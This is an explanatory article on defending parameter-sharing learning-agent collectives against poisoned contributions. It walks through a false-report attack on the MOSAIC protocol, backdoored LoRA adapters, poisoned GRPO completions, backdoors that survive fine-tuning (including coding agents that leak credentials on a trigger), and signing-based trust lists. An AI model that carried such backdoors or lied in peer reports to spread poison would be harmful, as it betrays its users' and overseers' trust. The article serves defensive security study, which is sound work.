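# Defending learning agents that share parameters against poisoned contributions: trusted sources, checks on links and peers, and network topology

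## How learning agents import each other's parameters

A learning agent is a program that gets better at a task through experience. Most are neural networks, which store what they have learned in their parameters, the thousands to billions of numbers that training gradually adjusts. These numbers are easy to copy, so an agent can gain a skill by loading the parameters of another agent that already has it, skipping much of the training. A collective is a group of agents that each learn from their own data and import parameters from one another. An agent's peers are the other members of its collective, and a contribution is one set of parameters that a peer sends.

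Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues (2024), in *A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge*, describe settings where such collectives could be useful. These include Mars missions, where a signal takes 6 to 40 minutes to make the round trip, and the defence of computer networks, where one machine could work out a response to a new attack and pass it to all the others. The same sharing would spread a bad response just as quickly, and an attacker who controls one peer can send parameters designed to harm any agent that loads them. Protecting a collective therefore means deciding whose contributions to admit, how to test them, how much influence to allow each one, and which agents should exchange parameters.

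### What agents send

The simplest option is for an agent to send every parameter in its model. It can instead send an update, which is the change that a round of training made to those parameters. In federated learning, the best-known scheme for training across many devices, each device trains on its local data and sends its update to a central server, which merges the updates into one shared model.

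Adapters and masks can carry a single skill. An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes a shared base model for one task. The usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), stores the change to a large weight matrix as the product of two thin ones. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, a rank-8 adapter needs 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

A mask selects some of the weights in a fixed network and adds none. Nath, Peridis and colleagues (2023), in *Sharing Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Knowledge via Modulating Masks*, gave every agent the same randomly initialised network, the backbone, and never trained it. Instead, each agent trained a score for every connection. A connection is on if its score is above zero and off otherwise. With backbone weights of 0.4, −0.7 and 0.2 and scores of 1.3, −0.5 and 0.1, the mask is 1, 0, 1, and the network computes with 0.4, 0 and 0.2. Stored as bits,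 a mask takes 1/32 of the space of a backbone with 32-bit weights. The experiments transferred the scores instead, because an agent that receives only bits must initialise new scores before it can train further.

Agents could send training data or a written explanation instead of parameters. Data can serve any kind of model, as Soltoggio and colleagues point out, but they take up bandwidth and expose any private information they contain. Parameters are compact and can be shared without sending the raw data, but the receiving agent needs a compatible model. A mask is useless without the right backbone, and an adapter is useless without its base model.

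For a defender, the more important difference is that parameters are harder to check before use. A receiver can look through data before training on them, and can read a text and disregard it. Attackers can poison data too, but the receiver at least runs the training on those data. Parameters come from a training run that the receiver never saw, and they change its behaviour as soon as it uses them. Nobody can reliably tell by inspecting a million parameters what the network will do with an input it has not yet received.

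### Gossip averaging

The simplest thing to do with peers' parameters is to average them. In gossip averaging, each agent repeatedly replaces its parameters with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours', the neighbours being the peers it exchanges with directly. If $x_i(t)$ stands for the parameters of agent $i$ after round $t$, the update is

$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_{j} w_{ij}\, x_j(t), \qquad w_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1,$$

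where $j$ runs over the agent itself and its neighbours, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight that agent $i$ puts on agent $j$. In a learning system each agent typically takes a training step on its own data between rounds of averaging.

Suppose three agents are connected in a line, A–B–C, and each has one parameter, with starting values of 0, 3 and 9. In each round, every agent replaces its value with a weighted average. A and C give two thirds of the weight to their own value and one third to B's, while B weights all three equally. The values are 1, 4 and 7 after one round, 2, 4 and 6 after two, and about 2.7, 4 and 5.3 after three. They continue to approach 4, the mean of the starting values. C's starting value affects A through B, even though A and C never exchange parameters directly.

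Now suppose that C ignores the rule and sends 9 in every round. A and B then gradually rise to 9, because the formula doesn't account for a value's quality. Robust alternatives to the average exist to address this problem.

Averaging has a second weakness, which appears even without an attacker. It suits agents that all need the same model, but when agents have conflicting tasks, a single set of parameters can end up serving none of them well. This is the argument for importing parameters selectively.

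### Selective import: the MOSAIC protocol

*Policy Search, Retrieval, and Composition via Task Similarity in Collaborative Agentic Systems* (Nath, Peridis and colleagues, 2025) presents MOSAIC (Modular Sharing and Composition in Collective Learning), an algorithm for agents that each have one task, which differs from agent to agent. The peer-reviewed version appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2026 (Nath, Peridis and colleagues, 2026). The agents use reinforcement learning, which means they learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. The strategy an agent learns is called its policy. All the agents share a fixed backbone and train masks over it.

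1. The agent summarises its task as a list of numbers, the task embedding. It takes 128 samples of its own experience (state, action, reward) and finds the cheapest way to match them to 50 reference points that all agents hold in common. Agents with similar experience get similar embeddings.
2. It broadcasts a query with its embedding, its current performance score and its network address. In the experiments this happened every 10 or 25 training iterations.
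3. Every peer replies with its own embedding, its own score and an identifier for its mask.
4. The agent applies two criteria to the replies and requests masks from the peers that pass both.
5. Those peers send their masks.
6. The agent combines the imported masks with its own and goes on training.

The first criterion is relevance, which MOSAIC measures by the cosine similarity between two embeddings. This is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, and MOSAIC requires a value above 0.5. For the second criterion, performance, the peer must report a higher score than the agent's own. For an agent with a score of 0.2, a peer with similarity 0.8 and score 0.6 passes. A peer with similarity 0.9 and score 0.1 fails on performance, and one with similarity 0.3 and score 0.95 fails on relevance. Nath and colleagues added the performance criterion because poorly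 trained policies often produce misleadingly similar embeddings. *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents* (2026) has a softer version of this criterion, in which the agent with the higher reward is more likely to pass on its policy when two agents meet.

Both numbers come from the peer's own reply and MOSAIC verifies neither, which leaves the door open to false performance reports.

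The combination step adds up scores and only then applies the threshold:

$$\text{mask} = g\Big(\beta_{\text{own}}\,\phi_{\text{own}} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \beta_k\,\phi_k\Big).$$

Here $\phi$ stands for a set of scores, $K$ for the number of imported masks, and $g$ for the threshold that turns positive sums into 1 and all others into 0. The weights start from the agent's normalised return $r$, its performance on a scale from 0 to 1:

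$$\beta_{\text{own}} = 0.5 + 0.5\,r, \qquad \beta_k = \frac{0.5\,(1-r)}{K}.$$

An agent with a return of 0.2 that has imported four masks gives its own mask a weight of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 and each import a weight of 0.5 × 0.8 / 4 = 0.1. The imports together get half the weight at a return of 0 and none at a return of 1. This rule makes sense for learning because a failing agent has little to lose, but it also leaves beginners the most exposed to poisoned masks. The imports' total share stays the same when fewer masks arrive, so if the same agent had only one import, it would give that mask a weight of 0.4.

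A peer whose scores get a weight of only 0.1 can still have a large effect by sending large scores. Suppose the agent's own score for some connection is −0.2, one import has +2 there, and the other three have 0. The sum is 0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.1 × 2 = 0.08, so the connection switches on even though the agent's own score is negative. Nath, D'Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation*, encountered this problem with masks that had not been poisoned. Their newer method, AMSC, rescales the scores to a common size before combining them. When they removed the rescaling, average performance over training fell from 0.94 to 0.89 on one benchmark and from 0.73 to 0.59 on another.

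After importing masks, a MOSAIC agent fine-tunes through ordinary training on its own task. This adjusts the agent's own scores and all the weights but leaves the imported scores unchanged, so an import that doesn't help can lose influence. The adjustment takes time. When agents imported at every iteration, performance dropped because each new batch of masks wiped out the adjustments to the last. Before a new batch comes in, the agent adds the current weighted scores together and stores the sum as its own mask, so old imports become part of the mask it can send to others.

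### What refusing all imports would cost

An agent could avoid every poisoned contribution by importing nothing. Its performance would then be the local-only baseline, and a defended collective that performs worse than this has no reason to share parameters. Nath and colleagues measured the baseline by running MOSAIC with communication switched off. The returns below are totals over all tasks of a benchmark, and the last column is calculated from them.

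| Benchmark | Tasks | With imports | Isolated | Lost by refusing imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image sequences (CT-graph) | 28 | 26.0 | 9.6 | 63% |
| Connected rooms (MiniHack) | 14 | 9.04 | 3.96 | 56% |
| Grid crossings (MiniGrid) | 14 | 11.67 | 10.78 | 8% |

The image benchmark has seven levels of difficulty, and rewards at the hardest level are so rare that an agent acting at random would almost never receive one. Isolated agents solved the two easiest levels and part of the third. On average, they failed on 18 of the 28 tasks, while communicating agents failed on 2. The agents with easy tasks learned first, and their masks gave the others a starting point that they had not found by trial and error.

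On the grid crossings, the benefit nearly disappears. Isolated agents reached a quarter of the maximum return after 46 iterations, compared with 55 for agents that imported parameters, and both groups reached half at about the same time. Importing agents were faster only in reaching three quarters, which took them 119 iterations, compared with 291 for isolated agents. On the same benchmark, a single policy forced to share its parameters across all 14 tasks, trained together with no protection against interference, reached 4.64, less than half of what the isolated agents achieved.

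How agents choose what to import strongly affects both their return and their learning speed. Without the similarity criterion, the return on the image benchmark fell from 26.0 to 20.1. Without the performance criterion, it ended at 25.6, but the agents needed 71 iterations instead of 37 to get halfway. When a fixed half-and-half split replaced the initial weights, performance dropped sharply at each import and then recovered. All peers in these tests were honest, meaning they followed the agreed procedure.

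The selection rule does not help on every task. In the 2026 follow-up, Nath and colleagues tested it on a single agent that chose among masks from its own earlier tasks, so no peers took part. They measured forward transfer, which is zero when earlier knowledge makes no difference and negative when it makes learning slower than starting from scratch. Forward transfer was 0.79 on a 28-task image benchmark, −0.50 on 16 grid-navigation tasks and −4.76 on ten robot-control tasks. How much an agent loses by refusing imports therefore depends heavily on the tasks, and a defender should measure that loss before deciding how much risk the imports are worth.

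### Malicious knowledge, and where to check for it

Soltoggio and colleagues name two main risks of a collective of learning agents. The first is malicious attacks or errors. Knowledge from another agent may be wrong or intended to deceive, and fast, automatic sharing makes the consequences worse. The second is the speed of sharing. Once a harmful capability has spread, deleting it from some agents, or shutting those agents down, may not get rid of it, and an agent that has merged it into its own model may be unable to unlearn it.

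They suggest relying on a close group of trusted agents or, "even more effectively", testing and validating acquired knowledge before use. The article contains no experiment on either remedy, so the ranking is a judgement, though a reasonable one. A trusted agent can make an honest mistake or be compromised by an intruder, and a test might catch both. But a test covers only the inputs that the tester tries, so it can miss a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger). Nath and colleagues also warn of model poisoning and of flawed policies that spread rapidly through systems like theirs, but they leave the safeguards to future work.

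A check can apply to a contribution or to the peer that sent it. In link validation, one receiver checks one contribution arriving over one connection, and the result applies only to that contribution. If agent A tests a mask from B and rejects it, A still does not know whether B's next mask is sound, and the result does not protect agent D, which has just imported a different mask from B. Node validation uses many observations to judge B as a source, and the verdict applies to everything B sends. Admitting B because of who runs it is a third approach, in which trust is granted before any observation. The terminology is not settled, and work on reputation, trust scores, update filtering and anomaly detection often describes the same checks under other names, so it helps to check exactly what a "validation" verdict applies to.

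MOSAIC validates links only partially and does not validate nodes. Its two criteria screen a peer's reply, but the agent never tests the mask itself before mixing it in. The agent also keeps no record of which peers helped. The fine-tuned weights contain some of that information, since they show how much the agent came to rely on each import, but the protocol resets them at every new import. As a result, a damaging mask does not affect how the agent treats its sender in the next round.

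The topology, the pattern of who exchanges parameters with whom, is the third thing a defender can work on. In MOSAIC every agent can contact every other, but agents exchange masks much more selectively. On the grid crossings, agents with easy tasks did well and passed the performance criterion early, then became preferred sources for the rest. A few agents can therefore acquire wide influence even when all agents have the same connections.

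The 2023 system of Nath and colleagues, a forerunner of MOSAIC, shows the same narrowing. Each agent sent on average about 2,706 queries, 187 replies and 28 masks. Unreliable connections are a poor protection against bad imports, because agents that fail to connect try again later. When random connection failures cut the queries to 136, each agent still sent 16 masks.

### Why an unusual contribution need not be malicious

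Any check on a link or a node requires a standard for what a normal contribution looks like. No single standard fits all honest peers, because their data and tasks differ and so their parameters do too. Machine-learning papers usually discuss this heterogeneity as non-IID data, meaning examples that are not independent draws from one common distribution. Devices in different places, or training at different times, collect different data even for the same task. In a collective like MOSAIC, the tasks also differ.

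The differences between agents are large. *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026) compares which parameters changed significantly in agents trained to operate different programs. The parameters changed in the agent for LibreOffice, an office suite, overlapped with those of the other agents by 35 to 45%, which the paper considers a high degree of overlap. On MOSAIC's image benchmark, task embeddings had an average similarity of about 0.85 within a group of related tasks and 0.40 across groups, so a typical honest peer from another group falls below the threshold of 0.5. This is the right outcome for learning, but it is not evidence against the peer.

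Usefulness is no better as a test of honesty. In one experiment, Nath and colleagues chose AMSC's earlier masks at random but kept their number and weights unchanged. On the 28-task image benchmark, average performance over training fell from 0.94 to 0.35, not far above the 0.22 of an agent that learned from scratch. Yet every mask came from an honest attempt, successful or not, at some other task. A receiver that penalizes peers for unhelpful masks will mostly penalize those working on different tasks.

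Peers that differ from the majority can also be useful. *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents* models agents that copy successful policies from each other. In this model, random mutations have to keep the policies diverse enough for the population to adapt. A defence that rejects whatever differs from the majority removes some of this diversity, and may still admit a poisoned contribution that looks ordinary.

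## What a poisoned contribution can do

A check that catches a peer sending random numbers can be useless against a peer sending an adapter that works well but has a hidden trigger. Every defence stops some attack, so defenders can tell whether a defence has worked only if they have written down what the attacker wants, knows and controls.

### Writing down the threat

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for this. It lists the attacker's objectives, access and knowledge, and the defender's objectives, access and resources. The template was written for a single victim adapting a single model, so a collective needs two more entries: how many peers the attacker controls, and what those peers can send the others.

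An attacker may try to make the receiver worse at everything, to cause a targeted error (such as a wrong answer to one kind of question), or to plant a backdoor. A defender can find a targeted error by testing ordinary questions of the right kind, but finding a backdoor requires the trigger, which only the attacker knows. According to *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025), early poisoning work around 2012 aimed to lower a model's overall performance. Backdoors followed in 2017, and in 2018 several groups planted them in federated learning by sending poisoned updates to the server.

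An attacker's knowledge may include the receiver's task, how the receiver will train after importing, and which defence is in place. An attacker who knows the defence can design an adaptive attack against it. Every member of a collective has the shared backbone and the protocol, so it is prudent to assume the attacker has them too.

A count of peers should include every identity, since one attacker may run many of them (Sybil identities). Their position in the network also matters.

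An attacker must control a peer to craft its parameters directly, but not to poison training data, because an honest peer that trains on bad data will send a poisoned contribution. A controlled peer can also make false reports about its own performance, which neighbours it has, or what they sent. It can also send different messages to different peers, which is characteristic of a Byzantine peer, one that may send anything.

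A peer can do harm by sending different messages to different receivers, even when each message looks reasonable to its receiver. Suppose two honest peers hold the values 4 and 6, and each averages equally with the other and with a liar. The liar always sends 0 to the first and 10 to the second. After one round the honest peers hold 10/3 ≈ 3.3 and 20/3 ≈ 6.7, and they stay there, although without the liar they would have agreed on 5. The first peer sees its honest neighbour 3.3 above it and the liar 3.3 below it, so it cannot tell from distance alone which of the two is lying.

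A threat model for a collective that shares masks might read as follows. Up to two of twelve peers are hostile. They know the protocol and the backbone but have never seen the receiver's test tasks. They can send any mask and any report, and can send different ones to different receivers. They want a backdoor that survives further training. The receiver can run each mask in a simulator and has 500 recorded episodes to test on. Changing one of these assumptions can change the right defence. For example, if the hostile peers only want to cause general damage, a short run in the simulator may be enough.

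The defender's resources need as much scrutiny as the attacker's. Li and colleagues warn that a defence can fail or even backfire when its examples of harmful behaviour don't match the attacker's goal. For instance, a collection of dangerous requests will not help find a backdoor that makes a model recommend one brand of medicine.

### A false report in MOSAIC

A dishonest agent may need little to attack the selective-import protocol MOSAIC. This is an inference from the published protocol, as Nath and colleagues did not test an attack on it.

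The query reveals the asking agent's embedding and score. A lying agent can send back a copy of that embedding, which gives a similarity of 1, and claim any score higher than the one it received. It needs no trained policy and doesn't have to know what the task is.

Suppose the asking agent has a return of 0.3. An honest peer with a related task replies with similarity 0.85 and score 0.5, the liar replies with similarity 1 and score 0.6, and both pass. MOSAIC's starting rule then gives the agent's own mask a weight of 0.65 and each imported mask a weight of 0.175. Without the liar, the honest peer's mask would have started at 0.35, so the lie also halves that mask's starting weight.

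The liar also learns from the query which agents to attack, since an agent with a low score will give its imports almost half the weight.

The receiver could reject exact copies of its embedding, since honest agents compute theirs from separate samples of experience and would almost never match it exactly. But a liar could alter the copy slightly and still get a similarity close to 1. It would be better for the receiver to keep its embedding private and compare the replies itself, so that a liar would have to guess the task. Even then, the claimed score would remain unverified until someone ran the mask.

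### Adapters that keep their task performance

A false report gets a contribution admitted. Recent work on adapters shows what an admitted contribution can hide.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, assume an attacker who downloads a public adapter, adds a backdoor and uploads the result as a working copy. The attacker has the adapter's weights, configuration and public description, but none of its training data. They tested their method, CBA, on four language-model adapters. The trigger was a fixed sentence for two of them and a topic for the other two. A mention of Joe Biden made the chat adapter produce negative, biased descriptions, and a mention of a basketball player in a medical question made the medical adapter recommend a particular brand. Each task has its own performance measure, so the scores below can be compared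 only within a row.

| Adapter's task | Task score, clean | Task score, poisoned | Attack success | Attacker's output without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether content is safe | 0.931 | 0.954 | 82% | 7% |
| Masking personal data | 0.957 | 0.963 | 77% | 18% |
| Answering medical questions | 0.649 | 0.643 | 67% | 34% |
| General chat | 0.830 | 0.816 | 78% | 35% |

A receiver that compared task scores would find nothing wrong, and in two cases would prefer the poisoned copy. A detector that inspects adapter weights also missed all four. The attack did less well on false triggers (last column), where the attacker's output appears without the trigger. Chen and colleagues stress that CBA cuts these by 50 to 70% compared with earlier methods, but for chat and medical questions they still occurred on about a third of the trigger-free test inputs. Someone who read the answers might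 well notice. The attacker can also choose a variant built for maximum effect, which raised attack success on the chat adapter to 94% but also raised false triggers to 75% and lowered the task score to 0.715.

Adapters for image generators can hide a backdoor with fewer side effects. In *When LoRA Betrays*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) present an attack called MasqLoRA and test it with an adapter for drawing cars. The prompt "a photo of a car" produced a car, but "a photo of a cool car" produced a cat, a dog or a plane, depending on the version. The attack succeeded 99.8% of the time on one base model and 99.6% on another. On a standard measure of how well images match their prompts, the backdoored adapters scored only slightly lower than benign ones, with 31.4 versus 32.4 on the first model and 32.0 versus 32.6 on the second.

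Ordinary training on the same kind of poisoned examples reached only about 5%. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the adapter's small size, which makes it hard to train opposite responses to two nearly identical prompts. A defender who concluded from a failed crude attack that adapters are safe would be wrong.

Agents often combine several imports, so it matters whether a backdoor survives mixing. When Lyu and colleagues loaded four MasqLoRA modules together, attack success fell from 99.8% to 91.6% for objects and from 81.4% to 65.5% for artistic styles. Image quality also fell, which a user might notice. All four modules carried backdoors, however, so the test did not measure how much three clean adapters would dilute one poisoned one.

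Attack figures also don't carry over reliably from one base model to another. When Li and colleagues reran published attacks under common conditions, they found that attacks that edit weights directly, which had worked on earlier language models, were much less effective on modern ones. Backdoors reported to transfer almost perfectly between languages in larger models failed entirely in models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. A defender should run the relevant attacks on the base model in use before relying on published figures, whether high or low.

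### Poison in shared answers

Agents can also poison each other without sending parameters. Blagoev and colleagues studied language models that train together by exchanging completions, the full text of their answers including the reasoning. The training method is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). For each question it collects a group of completions and gives each a reward, here 1 for a correct final answer in the required format and 0 otherwise. It then computes an advantage for completion $i$,

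$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes completions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

An attacker can exploit the fact that every word in a completion gets the same advantage. If the final answer is right, a planted phrase in the reasoning gets as much credit as the arithmetic. Suppose 3 of 12 completions come from an attacker and are correct, while the 9 honest ones are all wrong. The mean reward is 0.25, the standard deviation is 0.43, and each poisoned completion gets an advantage of 1.73. Later in training, when 6 of the 9 honest completions are also correct, that advantage falls to 0.58. Collectives are therefore most vulnerable when their members are still bad at the task. The same is true in MOSAIC, though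 for a different reason.

The main experiments used one malicious model and three honest models with 1.5 billion parameters each. Each experiment ran for 100 iterations, with five repetitions. Blagoev and colleagues also tried two defences. In the first, each model checked whether every word fragment in a completion was among the 50 it considered most likely at that point. In the second, a separate 14-billion-parameter model judged each completion.

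| Planted behaviour | Effect on honest models | Likelihood check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed phrase in the reasoning | In almost all completions within 40 iterations | Stops it | Stops it |
| Use of the attacker's software library | In over half of completions | Stops it | Stops it |
| 2 + 2 = 5 or 2 × 2 = 5 | In about 90% of relevant completions | Fails | Works only after about 50 iterations |
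| Needlessly long answers | Length more than doubles | Fails | Fails |

The long answers get through because they are correct and because the attacker picks them from the shared model's own outputs. A length limit would help, but it would also cut off some honest long answers. The judge accepted only 2 to 4% of the poisoned completions in a separate test, but it also rejected a quarter of the good honest ones. When the models in training acted as their own judges, they ended up accepting everything, because they were rewarded for correct answers but not for spotting poison. None of the attackers adapted to the defences, so these results are a best case for the defender.

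The number of peers an attacker needs depends on how the collective divides its work. If all peers answer the same questions, the poisoned completions compete with honest ones, and the attack failed when the share of malicious peers was very low. If each peer picks its own questions and supplies all the completions for them, lowering that share made little difference. The false arithmetic requires this second arrangement, because the attacker must choose questions in which two and two come up.

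This evidence concerns shared text, which a receiver can at least read, but the problem with the reward also applies to shared parameters. A policy can earn a high score and still contain something the score doesn't measure, so even a truthful performance report would not show that a mask is safe.

### Why honest training may not remove it

Further training on the receiver's own data does less to clean imported parameters than one would expect, because training corrects only the mistakes that its data bring out. If the trigger never occurs in those data, training never penalises the agent's response to it, and any loss of the backdoor is a side effect of learning something else.

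For a small training step the side effect has a simple form. Let $L_b$ be the backdoor loss, which is low when the trigger reliably produces the attacker's output. Let $g_b$ be its gradient, $g_c$ the gradient of the loss on clean data, and $\eta$ the step size. One step on clean data changes the parameters by $-\eta g_c$, so

$$L_b^{\text{after}} \approx L_b^{\text{before}} - \eta\, g_b \cdot g_c.$$

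If the two gradients conflict, the last term raises the backdoor loss and the backdoor fades. If they are at right angles, the backdoor barely changes. If they point the same way, honest training strengthens the backdoor.

Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) reported evidence for this account in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*. In one comparison, a backdoor whose gradient had a cosine similarity of 0.20 with the clean gradient fell from 100% to 70% attack success after clean training, while one with a similarity of 0.60 stayed at 100%. The approximation alone would not predict the drop to 70%, since 0.20 is still positive, but it describes a single small step, and Cui and colleagues measured similarity only at the model's last layer. Over several rounds of fine-tuning, representative older backdoors lost 50 to 70% of their effect, while one designed to last kept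 over 99%.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested a more demanding case, in which software-engineering agents respond to a trigger in the code by sending a file of credentials to the attacker. A developer who didn't know about the backdoor trained each agent on successful examples and then by reinforcement learning. The attacker knew the type of task but had no access to the developer's data. The percentages are attack success rates.

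| Model size (parameters) | Backdoor | After training on examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Ordinary | 8% | 7% |
| 3 billion | Hardened before release | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | Ordinary | 20% | 20% |
| 7 billion | Hardened before release | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | Ordinary | 7% | 8% |
| 30 billion | Hardened before release | 37% | 36% |

The ordinary backdoors started with a 100% success rate, so training on examples removed most of the backdoor behavior and reinforcement learning removed almost none. Each figure comes from 100 triggered inputs, so differences of one or two points are meaningless. Even a 7% success rate is high when a single success reveals a password, and an attacker who can place the trigger often gets many attempts.

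The task results are mixed for the attacker. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the versions with the ordinary and the hardened backdoor both solved 9% of 300 programming tasks, so hardening did not visibly reduce performance. On the 30-billion-parameter model, the clean original solved 33.7% and the version with the ordinary backdoor only 6.7%. A receiver that knew the original's score would have had good reason to refuse the backdoored version.

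### How honest peers pass it on

If an import survives the receiver's training, the receiver can pass it on to other agents. In MOSAIC this happens because an agent's own mask absorbs its earlier imports. For example, suppose the agent that gave the liar's mask a weight of 0.175 and its own 0.65 receives a request from a second agent. The first agent replies with its true embedding and true score, passes both criteria and sends the combined mask. If fine-tuning has left the weights unchanged and the second agent gives this import a weight of 0.4, the liar's scores arrive with a weight of 0.4 × 0.175 = 0.07, although the liar and the second agent have never been in contact.

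The poison now has a smaller weight, but the first agent's own scores shrink by the same factor, so the proportion of poison in the mask is unchanged. Only further training and other imports dilute it. Nath and colleagues did not measure this either, and how much harm survives two or three such steps is an open question. Blocking the liar would not protect the second agent, because it imports only from an honest peer that has followed every rule.

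The GRPO experiments show a version of this. Once the honest models had learned the planted phrase, they wrote it into almost all of their own completions and sent those to one another, so most of the poisoned text in circulation could then come from honest peers. A collective can recover when the poison lowers its reward. With the judge in place, the wrong steps in the false arithmetic reduced the models' reward, and the models eventually unlearned them. A backdoor whose trigger never comes up in training does not reduce reward, so it would not be unlearned this way.

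### What the importing agent would notice

The table applies to an agent that monitors its own performance and reads some of its outputs, but runs no special tests on imports. Several entries are inferences from the mechanisms above.

| Attack | What the agent would notice | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| General damage | A drop in performance soon after importing | Which import caused it, if several arrived together |
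| Targeted error | Wrong results on one kind of input, if that kind comes up | The error, if overall scores barely move |
| Backdoor in an adapter | Perhaps the attacker's output on some ordinary inputs | The response to the trigger |
| Backdoor hardened against training | Normal progress on its own task | That the backdoor is still active |
| Needlessly long answers | Higher running costs | Any fault in the answers, which are correct |
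| False report of similarity or performance | An import that doesn't help | The lie, since honest imports can also fail to help |
| Different messages to different peers | Slow or failed agreement with its neighbours | The contradiction, unless receivers compare messages |
| Poison passed on by an honest peer | A normal contribution from a peer with a good record | The original source |

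## Restricting imports to trusted sources

A receiver that can't detect a backdoor in an adapter can still protect itself by importing adapters only from a list of trusted peers and publishers. This blocks an easy attack that Li and colleagues call adapter distribution, in which the attacker releases a backdoored adapter on an open sharing platform and waits for people to download it. The attacker needs no access to anyone's training.

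### Deciding whom to admit

In *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends that the receiver first decide whether it trusts an identity, and only then check that a contribution comes from that identity. Cryptography helps only with the second step.

For the first step, the receiver's operator needs to know who runs the source, where its training data come from, who can release a contribution, and how the source protects its signing key. The operator should also ask where the source gets its own imports, since an honest peer can pass on poison it received from someone else. Good past behaviour is also useful evidence, but a new source has no track record.

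Each entry in the list should record the source's name, its key or the service that verifies its identity, why it was admitted, and when the entry expires. An entry can also limit what the source may send. For example, a peer admitted for its navigation masks doesn't need permission to send an adapter that handles passwords. CoSAI gives the example of a rule against models in pickle format, a Python file format that can run code when a program loads it.

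### Binding an identity to a key

The source creates a digital signature with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The receiver still has to know whose public key it is. In a small collective, the operators can exchange keys when they set up the agents. Larger groups usually rely on certificates, in which an authority vouches that a key belongs to a particular identity.

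Anyone who steals a long-lived private key can sign malicious files for as long as receivers accept the key. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, reduces this risk by using keys that last for one signing session. According to the *security model* of PyPI, the main index of Python packages, the signer logs in through an identity provider, receives a token, and creates a temporary key pair. The signer sends the token and the public key to Sigstore's certificate authority, which checks the token and returns a certificate that binds the signer's identity to the key. The signer can then sign and throw the private key away.

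The receiver now has to trust the identity provider and the certificate authority as well as the source. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, five keyholders from different companies and academic institutions look after the root that all its certificates depend on. The authority must record every certificate in a public log, and receivers must refuse any certificate that is missing from it. A source that monitors the log can therefore spot a certificate issued in its name that it never requested, though perhaps only after someone has used it.

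Temporary keys give less protection to a collective that exchanges parameters automatically. MOSAIC agents request masks too often for a human to approve each one, so the agent's software would have to sign them. An intruder who controlled the agent's machine could then make the software sign a poisoned mask.

### One import, step by step

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for signed models, developed through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The signer lists every file in a manifest along with its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one weight changes. The signer then signs the manifest and stores the result in a separate signature file.

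Suppose agent A wants a navigation adapter from a laboratory on its list. The adapter consists of a weights file and a configuration file.

1. When training ends, the laboratory runs the signing tool on the folder. The tool computes both hashes and writes the manifest.
2. An engineer logs in, Sigstore issues a certificate for the laboratory's identity, and the tool signs the manifest.
3. The laboratory uploads the two adapter files and the signature file to a model hub.
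4. Agent A downloads all three. It looks up the laboratory's identity and identity provider in its own list.
5. A runs the command `model_signing verify` with the folder, the signature file, and the identity and provider from the list.
6. The tool checks the certificate and the signature, recomputes the hashes of the downloaded files, and compares them with the manifest. A single mismatch makes the check fail.
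7. If the check succeeds, A stores the adapter and can start testing what it does.

The fourth step is easy to get wrong. If A took the expected identity from the download, an attacker could sign a poisoned adapter in its own name and pass the check. The instructions in NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* contain a less obvious version of this problem. Users fetch the model, the signature and the certificate from NVIDIA's own catalogue, NGC, so an intruder who controlled the catalogue could replace all three. A receiver would notice the change if it had saved the certificate when it first admitted NVIDIA and confirmed it through another channel.

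CoSAI advises producers to sign a model as soon as possible after training, because an insider could alter it before publication. It advises receivers to check the signature after downloading the model and again just before loading it.

Signed models were rare at first. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in only 132 of 63,182 model repositories (0.21%) on Hugging Face, a public hub for models and datasets. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) notes that Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys, so outsiders had to rely on the hub's own interface to check signatures. Both findings concern an older signing method than OMS. NVIDIA has used OMS since March 2025 to sign every model it publishes in NGC, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's data-science platform. A receiver that requires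 signatures may still have to exclude sources it would otherwise trust. A private collective can avoid this by requiring all its members to sign.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with control of the source's key or account signed exactly these files, and that nobody has changed them since. It does not prove that the parameters are harmless or that the signer trained them.

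| What happened | Signature check | Outcome with a trusted-source list |
|---|---|---|
| A hub alters the weights after signing | Fails | Rejected |
| A stranger backdoors a public adapter and signs the copy | Valid, but for an unlisted identity | Rejected |
| A listed source unknowingly trains on poisoned data | Passes | Admitted |
| An intruder signs with a listed source's key | Passes | Admitted |
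| A listed source turns hostile | Passes | Admitted |
| An attacker resends an old version with a known fault | Passes | Admitted, unless the receiver checks the version |

The list would therefore stop the attacker that Chen and colleagues studied, unless the attacker can sign as a listed source. It would not block the same backdoor in an adapter from a listed laboratory.

Signatures can also cover statements about a model. CoSAI distinguishes claims about a file's integrity, about the inputs and process used to make the model, and about properties such as a test score. A peer can still sign a false score, but it can't later deny making the claim, and the receiver can show the signed claim to others.

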